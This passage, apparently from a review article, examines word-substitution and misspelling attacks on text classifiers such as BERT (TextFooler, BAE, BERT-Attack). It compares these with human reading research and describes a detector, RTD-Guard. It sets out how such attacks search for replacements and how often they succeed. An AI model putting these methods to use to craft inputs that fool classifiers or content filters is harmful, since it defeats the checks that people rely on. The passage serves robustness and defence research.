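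Multiplying these figures suggests that the classifier changed its answer while readers did not for roughly 28% of the reviews that people altered and 92% of those that TextFooler altered. The TextFooler figure is weaker evidence of a gap between readers and models than it appears, because it measures only sentiment and includes substitutions such as "neatest" for "dullest". The figure for human alterations shows that people found it hard to mislead the model while preserving the meaning, even when they could see the model's response.

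Choosing between two labels is also an easy test. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) describes a stricter one that uses questions about a passage. Two annotators read the altered passage and pick out the shortest stretch of text that answers the question, or leave the answer blank, and a third annotator settles disagreements. This shows whether a reader can still find a particular piece of information.

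### Noticing a replaced word

Readers often sense that something is wrong with a text even when they can label it. Morris and colleagues mixed real film-review sentences with ones that TextFooler had altered, and people told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues identified 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer and picked out 52.38% of the altered words. They knew a program had changed some of the texts, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary readers.

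Replacements may be harder to notice in longer documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing tried to find altered passages in research papers. Synonym replacements were hard to detect, even for evaluators who knew about the attack.

Software's replacements may stand out partly because they are rare words. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) compared how often the original and replacement words occurred in the classifier's training texts, using only examples that had kept their sentiment. The average differences they report mean that TextFooler's replacements were about twelve times rarer than the originals, while those that people chose were less than twice as rare. People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of most of the software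 attacks.

But people can notice an odd word and still understand the sentence. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which almost anyone would find strange but most people would still take as praise. An attack can also escape notice while changing the meaning. The review with "neatest" scored 4.0 out of 5 for naturalness, although its key word had been reversed.

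### What is left after stricter filtering

To test whether models still fail without the bad replacements that critics found, Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters until people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They raised the required similarity between original and replacement words from 0.5, the setting in the version they used, to 0.9. They also required a sentence similarity of 0.98 and added the grammar checker. The table shows the results for BERT.

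| Task | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Textual entailment (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| Textual entailment (MNLI) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Most of the successes disappeared, and people found the remaining examples harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time instead of 69.2%. Morris and colleagues also tried a much more thorough search with the same strict filters. It made more than 160 times as many queries, but success on short film reviews rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, so a weak search does not explain the low success rates.

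Hauser and colleagues found that part of TextFooler's success came from a flaw in how it checked similarity. As it replaced words one by one, it compared each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes could add up to a large one. Comparing every version with the original, with essentially the same similarity limits, cut the success rate from 84.99% to 24.95% on news items and from 90.47% to 49.22% on business reviews. Moderately stricter limits, of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, reduced it further to 7.51% and 11.09%.

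None of these filters cleanly separates good replacements from bad ones. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity poorly distinguishes synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for the wrong one. Sentence similarity hardly distinguishes synonyms from antonyms, because two sentences that share most of their words get similar embeddings. The grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. Some examples that pass the strict filters are therefore still faulty.

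Hauser and colleagues point out that the filters can also be too strict, since the limits set by Morris and colleagues exclude some replacements that raters had accepted. The share of texts with a valid and damaging replacement could therefore be higher or lower than the success rates after filtering. For BERT, a reasonable estimate is that such a replacement exists for roughly 5% to 15% of the texts it first classified correctly, whereas the original attacks suggested 85% to 95%.

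This gap is much smaller, but it still matters. In those cases the model changes its answer after an edit that people, on average, accept as harmless. However, the figure comes from a deliberate search and not from ordinary writing.

The gap between people and models is larger for spelling. One typo in a well-chosen word lowered BERT's accuracy by 24 percentage points, while people could restore most of a text in which nearly every character had been changed. The evidence lacks an experiment in which people and models do the same task on the same misspelled sentences and people's times are recorded.

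These results also leave less for semantic association to explain. It is a poor explanation for how raters handled the review containing "neatest", because recovering the original "dullest" would mean reversing the word's meaning, and the rest of the review was enough to give them the right label.

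## Do readers connect a replaced word with the original?

Psychologists have studied for about fifty years what happens when people read a word other than the one they expected. They have measured reaction times, brain responses and answers to questions, nearly always using sentences written for the laboratory rather than adversarial examples. Their results are still relevant to the second claim of the semantic-association explanation, that readers understand perturbed text by connecting each replacement word with the original.

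### Priming and spreading activation

People recognise a word faster if they have just read a related one, an effect called semantic priming. In a typical experiment, called a lexical decision task, participants see strings of letters on a screen and press one key for a real word and another for a made-up one. They respond to "tiger" more quickly after "lion" than after an unrelated word.

The standard explanation is spreading activation, which Collins and Loftus set out in 1975, extending Quillian's theory from the 1960s. They treat memory as a network that links related concepts. Reading a word activates its concept, and the activation spreads along the links to neighbouring concepts. Some of it remains there for a while, making those concepts easier to retrieve. In this theory, people search memory by letting activation spread from two or more concepts until the paths meet.

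The idea of meeting paths fits Huang and Chen's account of disguised Chinese words, although they don't mention it. A reader told that a plot is "too take-clothes" has two starting points, the strange phrase and the rest of the sentence, and activation from both could meet at "naive".

Activation can also travel more than one step. "Lion" makes "stripes" easier to process, even though participants never see "tiger", the obvious link between the two words. Balota and Lorch (1986) found this effect when participants read the second word aloud, but not when they made lexical decisions. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, found it in lexical decisions as well. This is the nearest laboratory parallel to Huang and Chen's chains of association. But both steps from "lion" to "stripes" are links of meaning, whereas the path from 幼稚 ("naive") to "take clothes"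 goes through a translation and then a resemblance in sound. Participants also have a much easier task, because they only need to recognise "stripes" on the screen, while a reader of perturbed text would have to come up with the missing word.

Priming is therefore weak evidence about whether a reader arrives at one particular word. "Sterling" is related to "superb", but also to "excellent", "silver" and "pound", and activation should spread to all of them. Associations can supply candidates, but the reader needs something else to choose among them, most obviously the rest of the sentence.

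### A brain response to unexpected words

Electrodes on the scalp can record how the brain responds to each word of a sentence. The signal from one word is too noisy to interpret, so researchers average it over many trials to get an event-related potential, or ERP. One part of the ERP, the N400, is a negative wave that starts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a word appears and peaks at about 400. *A time and place for language comprehension* gives the famous example "He spread his warm bread with socks", where "socks" produces a larger N400 than "butter" would.

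Researchers disagree about whether the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory or of fitting that meaning into the context. On either view, a smaller N400 means the reader found the word easier to process.

Federmeier and Kutas used the N400 in 1999 to compare two kinds of unexpected word. In one of their passages, people wanted a hotel to look more like a tropical resort, so they planted something along the driveway. The expected ending is "palms", and the two unexpected endings are "pines", another tree, and "tulips", a flower. "Palms" produced the smallest N400 and "tulips" the largest, with "pines" in between. Readers thus found an unexpected word easier when it belonged to the same category as the expected one.

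Readers may have expected a tall tree before they saw "pines", rather than seeing "pines" and then thinking of "palms". In a review of this research, Kutas and Federmeier (2000) argue that the brain, particularly the left hemisphere, activates the meaning of a coming word before it appears. If so, "pines" would be easier because it shares features with what the passage had led readers to expect, and they would not need to go back and retrieve "palms".

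Later work supports this reading by showing that the size of the N400 depends on how far the context has prepared the reader for the meaning of the word that appears, rather than on whether a prediction failed. An unexpected word produces about as large an N400 after a context that strongly suggested another word as after one that suggested no particular word.

Ease of processing is also a poor sign that a replacement preserves the message. Readers process "pines" more easily than "tulips" in place of "palms", but a hotel lined with pines doesn't look much like a tropical resort, so the swap still spoils the point of the passage.

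### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this effect, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. In their first experiment, people missed the wrong name about 52% of the time. In a second experiment, people judged statements based on the questions as true or false, and missed the wrong name 26.5% of the time. The first figure comes from only four questions, but other researchers have found the effect many times since.

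The illusion depends on the replacement being related to the original word. *The Moses illusion* reports that the illusion disappears when the question names Nixon instead of Moses, and offers a two-stage explanation. A reader first checks roughly whether the question matches what they know, and inspects the words closely only if something seems wrong. Nixon fails the rough check, but Moses passes because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water.

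A resemblance between names can have the same effect. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a question that replaces Neil Armstrong with Louis Armstrong as the man who spoke a famous line when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept the question, although they know Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. The two men have little in common except a surname. This fits Huang and Chen's decision to extend association from meaning to sound and shape.

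The Moses question can be seen as a perturbation that replaces one word of an ordinary question with a related word. People still give the original answer, which is what researchers mean by robustness. But the replacement changes the question's meaning, and the literal answer is now "none". The similarity between the words lets readers tolerate the replacement, and it also keeps them from noticing that the question is about a different person.

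Whether "two" is a good answer depends on what the writer meant. A reader who gives it has understood the question if "Moses" was a slip for "Noah", but has missed the trick if the writer chose the name deliberately. Tests that compare labels before and after a perturbation can't distinguish understanding from inattention, because both produce the original label. Some of the robustness that people show on such tests may therefore be inattention. A classifier that changes its answer when a word is replaced by one with a different meaning could even be more accurate than a person who keeps the original answer.

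The illusion is weak evidence that people retrieve the original word. A rough match between the question and the story of the flood is enough to produce the answer "two", even if the name "Noah" never comes to mind. In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser describe the common view that people who fall for such questions rely more on what they already know than on the words in front of them.

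### Good-enough reading

The Moses illusion is one example of a wider pattern. Ferreira and other psychologists argue that readers often settle for a good enough interpretation and don't work out every detail. For example, when people have to identify who did what in "The dog was bitten by the man", they sometimes name the dog as the biter, which is the more usual event but the opposite of what the sentence means.

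A subtler case is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". At first, the man seems to have hunted the deer. The word "ran" then shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause, so the sentence doesn't say what the man was hunting. In 2001, Christianson and colleagues asked people whether the man hunted the deer. Participants said yes significantly more often than when a comma followed "hunted". Most also agreed, correctly, that the deer ran into the woods. They had apparently kept the first interpretation alongside the second, although no grammatical analysis of the sentence allows both.

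Good-enough reading could explain part of people's tolerance of perturbed text. Someone who only has to decide whether a review is favourable may barely process a replaced adverb. They don't need to connect the replacement with the original, because neither word contributes much to the decision.

*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025) describes a disagreement about this evidence. Some researchers think people misinterpret these sentences as they read them. Others think people interpret them correctly but make mistakes later, when they answer the experimenter's question. If the second group is right, the errors come partly from the task and are weaker evidence about ordinary reading.

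### Noisy-channel inference

Good-enough reading sounds like carelessness, but the same behaviour may be sensible. Writers make slips and readers misread, so the words a reader perceives are not always the words the writer intended. A sensible reader allows for this. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) gives the rule for such a reader in the form of Bayes' theorem, which amounts to this:

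P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

The left-hand side is the probability that the writer intended a certain message, given the text the reader saw. P(intended) is how likely anyone was to write that message, and P(seen | intended) is how likely that message was to end up as the text the reader saw. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the reader can compare two candidate messages by comparing their products of these two probabilities.

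In the sentence "The doctor wrote a perception for antibiotics", the writer may have meant "prescription", or may really have meant "perception". By comparison, the writer of "We watched a film last night" could have used "movie" instead of "film". All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Word seen | Word intended | P(intended) | P(seen \| intended) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perception | prescription | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
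| perception | perception | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.00000099 |
| film | movie | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| film | film | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

"Prescription" is about 10 times as likely as "perception" to be the word the writer meant. Writers seldom write "perception" when they mean "prescription", but hardly anyone has reason to write about a doctor's perception for antibiotics, so a slip is the better explanation. In the second sentence, "film" is 990 times as likely as "movie" to be the intended word, so the reader has no reason to look for another.

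With these numbers, a reader would infer a different word only if it was more than 990 times as likely in that sentence as the one on the page. Few synonyms differ that much in likelihood. TextFooler's replacements were about twelve times rarer than the originals on average, and if the same ratio held within the sentence, the literal reading would still be favored by about 80 to 1. A reader who follows this rule will assume that "sterling" is the intended word. The rule predicts that readers will recover the original from misspellings and from replacements that make no sense in context.

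Association between the two words affects only half of this calculation, P(seen | intended), while the context determines P(intended). In one of Huang and Chen's examples, a review thanks a courier, says he was fairly quick and praises the service. The attack replaced 快, "fast", with 发思特 (*fā sī tè*), three characters that make no sense together but sound like the English word "fast". The context leaves few possibilities apart from "fast" and "slow", and the sound points to "fast". A reader who had never seen Chinese words disguised this way would consider the substitution very unlikely and might not recognise it.

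### Levy's model and the experiments on sentences

Early models of reading took the words of a sentence as certain and asked only how a reader works out their grammar. Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, dropped that assumption. In his model, the reader also considers sentences close to the one on the page. He measured closeness by Levenshtein distance, the number of letters one has to insert, delete or change to turn one string into the other. Each edit makes a candidate less probable by a fixed factor:

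P(seen | intended) ∝ 2^(−λd)

Here d is the distance and λ is the penalty for each edit. A penalty of 5, for example, makes a candidate 32 times less probable for each edited letter. A low penalty represents a setting in which errors are common.

Levy applied the model to the puzzle of the hunted deer. The writer could have intended "While the man hunted it the deer ran into the woods" and left out "it". In that sentence, the deer ran and the man may well have hunted it. Levy built a small grammar from a collection of American English and ran the model on 22 sets of sentences from the original experiments, at nine levels of noise. The model produced this kind of interpretation more often for the ambiguous sentences than for the versions with a comma, as people had, and the comma version never produced more of them. The model reproduces a pattern in people's answers, but that doesn't show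 that readers go through the same steps.

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested the approach on readers with sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Many people take this to mean that the daughter received the candle, as if the writer had left out "to". Gibson and colleagues made four predictions, and all four held:

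- Readers move away from the literal meaning towards a plausible one, especially if it takes few edits to get there.
- They assume more readily that a word has dropped out than that one has crept in. A dropped word must be one of the few in the sentence, whereas an extra word could be any word in the language, so any particular insertion is less probable.
- They depart from the literal meaning more often when the text around it contains many errors.
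- They depart from it less often when the text contains many strange but intended statements.

The third prediction matters for tests with perturbed text. People who know that a program altered the sentences, or who have just read a dozen altered ones, have reason to expect errors and should recover more words than they would in ordinary reading. Under the fourth prediction, people who often read absurd or playful writing should recover fewer, because they have less reason to correct an odd sentence.

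Readers also seem to know which errors are common. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* (2026) reports that people correcting sentences in which subject and verb disagree changed the verb more often than the subject. They changed the subject most often when it was singular and both the verb and a nearby noun were plural, as in "The key to the cabinets are rusty". According to the paper, these choices follow the errors that speakers make. Synonym attacks don't resemble such errors. Nobody who means "superb" writes "sterling" by accident, so readers have no reason from experience to change one back into the other.

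### Swapped letters

Levenshtein distance is a crude measure of how similar two words look. Both "herat" and "beard" are two changes away from "heart", but "herat" looks far more like it.

Research on word recognition explains the difference. Readers seem to register which letters a word contains more precisely than their positions. The main evidence comes from priming experiments that flash a misspelling for about a twentieth of a second, too briefly for most people to notice. People recognise "judge" faster after seeing "jugde" than after seeing a string that replaces the "d" and "g" with other letters.

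Some models explain this by representing a word as a set of ordered pairs of letters, including pairs that aren't adjacent. In the simplest version, "heart" consists of ten pairs: he, ha, hr, ht, ea, er, et, ar, at and rt. "Herat" has nine of them, with "ra" instead of "ar". "Beard" shares just three: ea, er and ar. Other models reach a similar result by treating each letter's position as approximate.

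Flexible coding of this kind would bring "heart" to mind before the reader had weighed the context. Context still helps when the misspelling is a real name, as "herat" is, but the link between the misspelling and the word comes from how people recognise print. Swapped letters are therefore the easiest case for the claim that readers retrieve the original, and association of meaning plays hardly any part in it. Flexible coding explains less about how people read look-alike characters or respellings such as "republikan", where the letters themselves differ.

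### Does the brain correct the word?

Noisy-channel inference describes what a reader concludes, but does not specify whether the reader corrects errors during reading. Ryskin, Stearns and colleagues (2020), in *The P600 ERP component as an index of rational error correction*, looked for signs of correction in the brain. The P600 is a positive wave, strongest between about 600 and 900 milliseconds after a word appears. It often follows grammatical errors and misspellings, and Ryskin and colleagues proposed that it reflects error correction.

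Participants read 160 sentences for comprehension and answered occasional questions about the content. Each sentence had four possible endings. One began "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing" and ended in "anecdote", "anecdotes", "hearse" or "antidote". Neither "hearse" nor "antidote" makes sense there. "Hearse" resembles no word that would fit, but "antidote" looks and sounds like "anecdote", so a reader can work out what the writer meant.

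In *Adaptation to noisy language input in real time*, Li, Ortega and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with adapted sentences and 48 people instead of 24. The table gives the average difference, in microvolts, from "anecdote". The figures for Li and colleagues cover only the participants who saw no added typing errors. A larger N400 appears as a more negative number, and a larger P600 as a more positive one.

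| Type of ending | N400, Ryskin | N400, Li | P600, Ryskin | P600, Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no sense ("hearse") | −4.09 | −1.41 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Ungrammatical ("anecdotes") | no clear effect | no clear effect | +2.10 | no clear effect |
| Resembles a sensible word ("antidote") | −1.37 | no clear effect | +1.34 | no clear effect |

In both experiments, readers found "antidote" much easier than "hearse", although both words were wrong. Li and colleagues also found that the N400 was smaller when the wrong word differed from the right one by fewer letters. Readers were evidently sensitive to the right word even though it wasn't on the screen.

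The evidence for a later correction is weaker. Ryskin and colleagues found a larger P600 for endings that had let other people guess the intended word. But this relationship largely reflected differences between the three types of error, and recoverability explained nothing further once the analysis accounted for error type. Li and colleagues found no P600 effect, even for grammatical errors, so their experiment may have been poor at eliciting one and is weak evidence against correction.

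It is also unclear when the correction happens. Li and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. A reader may misperceive "antidote" as "anecdote" and never notice the error. A reader may notice the unexpected form and correct it before retrieving what "antidote" means, or may retrieve that meaning first and correct it afterwards. To test these possibilities, they gave half the participants extra sentences with obvious typing errors, such as "firetan" for "fireman". The errors made no overall difference. Some responses changed during the session, but in opposite directions for different groups of readers, so people may not all do the same thing.

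Reading speed could matter too. Ito and colleagues found in 2016 that words resembling the expected word produced a smaller N400 when a new word appeared every 700 milliseconds, but not when one appeared every 500. The "antidote" experiments found an advantage at 500 milliseconds, so the results don't fully agree. Ordinary silent reading is about twice as fast as the 500-millisecond pace.

*Heuristic interpretation as rational inference* (Li and Ettinger, 2023) presents a computational model of both brain responses that combines rough interpretation with noisy-channel inference. The two explanations are compatible because a reader can guess quickly from context and still reject the guess if it differs too much from the words on the page.

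### Which kind of association?

"Association" could mean understanding the replacement word, retrieving the original word, or inferring the message from context. The findings don't all support the same interpretation.

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Semantic priming | Links that retrieval could use, though participants never had to produce a missing word |
| Smaller N400 for "pines" than for "tulips" | Inference from context, which prepares the meaning in advance |
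| Moses illusion | Inference from context, with relatedness hiding the wrong word |
| Good-enough reading | Inference from context |
| Noisy-channel inference, for synonyms such as "film" | Understanding the replacement word |
| Noisy-channel inference, for errors such as "perception" | Retrieving the original word, with help from context |
| Flexible coding of letter positions | Retrieving the original word through its shape |
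| Smaller N400 for "antidote" than for "hearse" | Retrieving or expecting the original word, through its form |

The second claim is therefore reasonable for misspellings and for nonsensical replacements that look or sound like the right word. For good synonyms, which most word-level attacks aim to use, the evidence suggests that readers understand the new word without connecting it to the original.

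This evidence is indirect because it comes from sentences that nobody designed to mislead a model. Huang and Chen's restoration task is the closest direct test, but it can't show that people look for the original wording when nobody asks them to. Kolk and colleagues found in 2003 that the brain's response to nonsensical words can depend on the reader's task. A P600 followed such words when people had to judge whether sentences were acceptable, but not when they were reading to understand. Ryskin and colleagues suggest that people looking for errors try to correct all kinds of oddities that they would otherwise leave uncorrected.

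In one of the larger studies of adversarial examples, Dyrmishi and colleagues had people label texts, spot the altered ones, look for grammatical errors, rate clarity, and judge whether each text preserved the original's meaning. These tasks don't show whether the original word came to mind. No published study appears to have tested whether readers spontaneously retrieve the original word from an adversarial example.

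A priming experiment could test this fairly simply. People would read adversarial examples for comprehension and, straight after the replacement word, make a lexical decision about either the original word or another word equally close in meaning to the replacement. If readers of "a sterling cast" retrieve the original, they should recognise "superb" faster than "excellent". That seems unlikely, since nothing in the text points to "superb" rather than "excellent". But after "take clothes", Chinese readers who know English should recognise 幼稚 faster than another word for "childish", because only 幼稚 is linked to that phrase through "naive".

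## Do neural models lack the connection between a word and its replacement?

A classifier that changes its answer when "sterling" replaces "superb" may represent no connection between the two words, or it may represent one that has too little influence on the answer. Low accuracy under attack is consistent with both possibilities, so it doesn't establish the third claim of the semantic-association explanation, that DNNs in general lack such connections.

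A toy model with invented numbers shows how a network can represent a connection between two words without using it. The model represents each word with two numbers. The first is high for any word that people use to judge films, and the second is positive for praise and negative for criticism. The classifier uses only the second number.

| Word | Embedding | Cosine similarity to "superb" | Contribution to the answer |
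|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (4, 1) | 1.00 | +1 |
| sterling | (4, 0) | 0.97 | 0 |
| dreadful | (4, −1) | 0.88 | −1 |

The embedding of "sterling" points in almost the same direction as that of "superb", so the model represents a strong connection between the two words. Replacing one with the other still removes the classifier's evidence of praise, because the classifier does not use the number that captures their similarity.

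### Closeness in embeddings

"Dreadful" is also close to "superb" in the table, and real embeddings have the same problem. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and "superb" and "dreadful" can both describe a film in much the same context. A high cosine similarity therefore shows that a model connects two words, but not that it treats them as synonyms.

Lake and Murphy (2021), in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, argue that models of this kind match human judgements of word similarity fairly well but fall short in many other respects as theories of how people represent word meaning. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "dogs" (0.67), "cat" (0.44) and "horse" (0.42). These are sensible, although "puppy" was no closer than "pig" (both 0.37). An older method listed "barked", "wagging" and "leash", which people associate with dogs but which aren't similar in meaning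 to "dog".

Huang and Chen's account relies on that difference between association and similarity, but embeddings mix the two. Lake and Murphy note that researchers have used the same cosine similarities to predict both how similar people find two words and how strongly one word primes the other, although these are psychologically different. For example, "cat" and "bowl" are associated, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone what a cat is.

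A single embedding per word also has to cover all the word's meanings, which would be awkward for "sterling", which is both a currency and a term of praise. Networks like BERT avoid this by recomputing each token's embedding from the rest of the sentence. Lake and Murphy tested this with "bank". In "She swims toward the bank", its embedding had a similarity of 0.74 to that of "shore" and 0.48 to that of "treasury". In "She deposits it at the bank", the similarity was 0.51 to "shore" and 0.55 to "treasury". The embedding had moved towards the right meaning, though the second difference is small. Lake and Murphy point out that such a shift falls far short of a detailed representation of what a bank is.

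They mainly object that the models learn words from other words, with too little connection to perception, action and people's goals. They showed photographs of animals sheltering under leaves or flowers to an image classifier that recognised ordinary umbrellas. The median rank of "umbrella" was 181st among the classifier's 1,000 labels. The models they examined are much older than today's LLMs. This weakness also probably has little to do with synonym swaps in film reviews, because a text classifier can learn that "sterling" is praise without having seen a cast of actors.

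### When BERT supplies the replacement

Some attacks provide a more direct argument against the third claim. Before being trained for any particular task, BERT was pretrained largely to predict hidden tokens from the surrounding text. BAE and BERT-Attack use this ability to propose replacements, and the model they attack is often itself a fine-tuned version of BERT.

BERT might predict both "superb" and "sterling" for the blank in "A ... cast lifts a dull plot". If a classifier built on BERT then labels the two resulting sentences differently, it is hard to argue that the network never had any information connecting the words, because the pretrained network predicted both for the same position. The fault would have to lie in fine-tuning or in how the classifier weighs the word when it assigns a label.

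TextFooler supports a similar argument. It uses embeddings and a separate DNN to choose replacement words, which it could not do if no neural model represented the connection between a word and its replacement.

But a word can fit the gap without preserving the meaning. "Dreadful" also fits before "cast", and a classifier is right to change its answer for it. This is a serious problem for the argument, because Hauser and colleagues' raters rejected nearly all the replacements from these two attacks. Most of these attacks' successes show only that the pretrained network could find a word of the right general kind.

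The model that proposes the words also differs slightly from the one that fails, because fine-tuning changes BERT's weights. It may weaken connections that the task seldom requires. A film-review classifier is trained on many labelled examples containing "superb" and perhaps none containing "sterling", so it has little opportunity to learn that the two words should count equally. TextFooler tends to choose rare replacements, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

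An attack reports only the replacements that succeed. TextFooler seldom succeeded against BERT once Morris and colleagues had tightened its filters, so perhaps BERT handles most good synonyms properly and the search finds the exceptions. But the stricter filters also leave fewer words to try, so the result can't show exactly how often BERT uses the connection between a word and its replacement.

The attacks therefore show only that pretrained networks hold information relating many replacements to the words they replace, and that classifiers built on these networks can still fail. They don't test whether a particular classifier has retained the link between a particular pair of words.

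### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, used another pretrained network to detect adversarial examples. The network, ELECTRA, learned from a different exercise called replaced token detection. In this exercise, one network hides about 15% of the tokens in a text and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. A second network, the discriminator, then has to label every token as original or replaced. ELECTRA's training data contained no adversarial examples, and Zhu and colleagues did not train it further. Their method has four steps:

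1. The discriminator gives every token a probability of being a replacement.
2. A program hides the five tokens with the highest probabilities behind a mask, a marker that stands for a missing token.
3. The target model classifies the text with and without the masks, and the program records how much its confidence in the first answer changes.
4. If the change is large enough, the program flags the text as adversarial.

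If c is the label that the target model gave the text x, and x′ is the masked version, the score is

S = (f(x, c) − f(x′, c))²

where f is the target model's confidence in that label. The standard threshold is 0.09, so a change in confidence of more than 0.3 raises the alarm. The method assumes that hiding a few odd tokens seldom changes the answer to an ordinary text, but upsets an adversarial example that depends on them.

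All the attacks in the test targeted a fine-tuned BERT. The table shows the share of adversarial examples the method caught when Zhu and colleagues allowed it to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts.

| Attack | News topics | Long film reviews | Business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| TextFooler with stricter limits | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

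Even ELECTRA's smallest version, with 14 million parameters, caught at least 90.9% in every case, so the ability evidently doesn't require a large network. The results for the stricter TextFooler are the most interesting, because it makes fewer poor replacements and people could barely tell its sentences from real ones. The comparison with people isn't fair, though, because the method also uses information about how the target model reacts.

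These figures measure detection of whole texts, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the discriminator found exactly the right words. The discriminator also doesn't identify the original word, so it can mark "sterling" as out of place without showing that the word replaced "superb". A reader who notices an odd word likewise still has to work out what the writer meant.

The masking step gives more evidence of why the classifier fails. In one example, TextFooler changed eleven words in a news story about an Olympic cycling medal, turning "medal" into "decorating" and "trial" into "experiments". BERT had classified the original story as sport with 99% confidence, but it classified the altered version as science and technology with 63% confidence. After the program masked five of the replacements, BERT classified the story as sport again, with 98% confidence.

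Once the five misleading words were hidden, the rest of the story was enough for BERT to get the right answer without recovering the original words, even with six other replacements still in place. Hiding the words didn't connect them to the originals, so the missing connection can't be the whole reason BERT failed in this case. The replacements must have pushed it towards the wrong label.

This is one of three worked examples, and masking restored the correct label in all three. Zhu and colleagues don't count how often it did so across the whole test. They report that deleting the suspicious words, or filling the gaps with a network's best guess, worked about as well for detection as masking them. The benefit came from removing the replacement, and adding a plausible substitute didn't increase it.

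### Word associations in large language models

Psychologists study associations directly by giving people a cue word and asking for the first word that comes to mind. The largest English collection, Small World of Words, has responses from about 100 people to each of more than 12,000 cues. Researchers have recently given LLMs the same cues to test them for association without a classification task.

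Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, collected more than a million sets of responses each from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters). Both models closely reproduced how strongly people relate words to one another, but their responses were less varied than people's, and their associations formed tighter clusters. A word's frequency among the models' responses also predicted people's reaction times less well than its frequency among people's responses.

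Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave 490 of the cues to three smaller models, 100 times each. They also measured how typical each response was, using the share of people who gave it:

typicality = (share for this response − average share) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation cover all the different responses people gave to the same cue. The results below use a temperature of 1, the usual setting for the randomness of a model's output.

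| Source of the responses | Different first responses per cue | Average typicality |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 1.4 | 2.56 |

When the cue was "beach", 47% of people said "sand", and Qwen2.5 gave that response every time. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to one prototypical person, whereas the smaller models behaved more like a group of people with some odd ideas. The typicality of the responses varied widely between cues, and all three models did badly on some cues.

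Rodriguez and colleagues also describe earlier work by Abramski and colleagues, who built networks from LLMs' associations and simulated activation spreading through them. The simulation predicted how quickly people recognised a word after a related one. So a psychological theory of human memory works to some extent on a language model's associations.

Other comparisons found larger differences. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), human and LLM association networks had fewer than half of their words in common. The human associations also better predicted how concrete or emotional people find a word. In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) tested 40 emotional words in Slovene. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses overlapped most with people's, at 23.33%, but they note that even two sets of human responses seldom overlap by more than 40%. The Slovene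 results are tentative because the test used only 40 cue words.

Together, the comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that neural models in general lack semantic association. LLMs readily produce common human associations, in some cases more reliably than any individual person would. They seldom produce unusual ones, so an attacker who wants to make a model fail while staying clear to a particular group of readers might use those. Still, the test shows which associations come first and can miss weaker ones, so a model that always produces "sand" for "beach" may also represent the link between "beach" and some rarer response.

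The evidence applies only partly to the classifiers that failed in 2019. Those were smaller networks fine-tuned to output only a label, so they cannot be prompted for word associations.

### How tokens hide spelling

The case for a missing connection is much stronger when a perturbation changes the spelling. The network receives each token as its entry number in a list, and the embedding stored under that number contains no record of the token's letters. If "person" is a single token, the network gets no direct information that it begins with "p" or resembles "persons".

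A misspelling can therefore replace familiar tokens with entirely different ones. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a typo turned "inspire" into "inspird", which BERT's software split into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd" (the ## marks a piece that continues a word). A reader sees a familiar word with one wrong letter at the end, while BERT receives three pieces whose embeddings mostly reflect their use in other words.

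Some misspellings change the tokens less. "Robustnesss", with an extra "s", becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s", so the first two tokens are the same as before. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that inserted letters harmed BERT least, while hitting the wrong key harmed it most.

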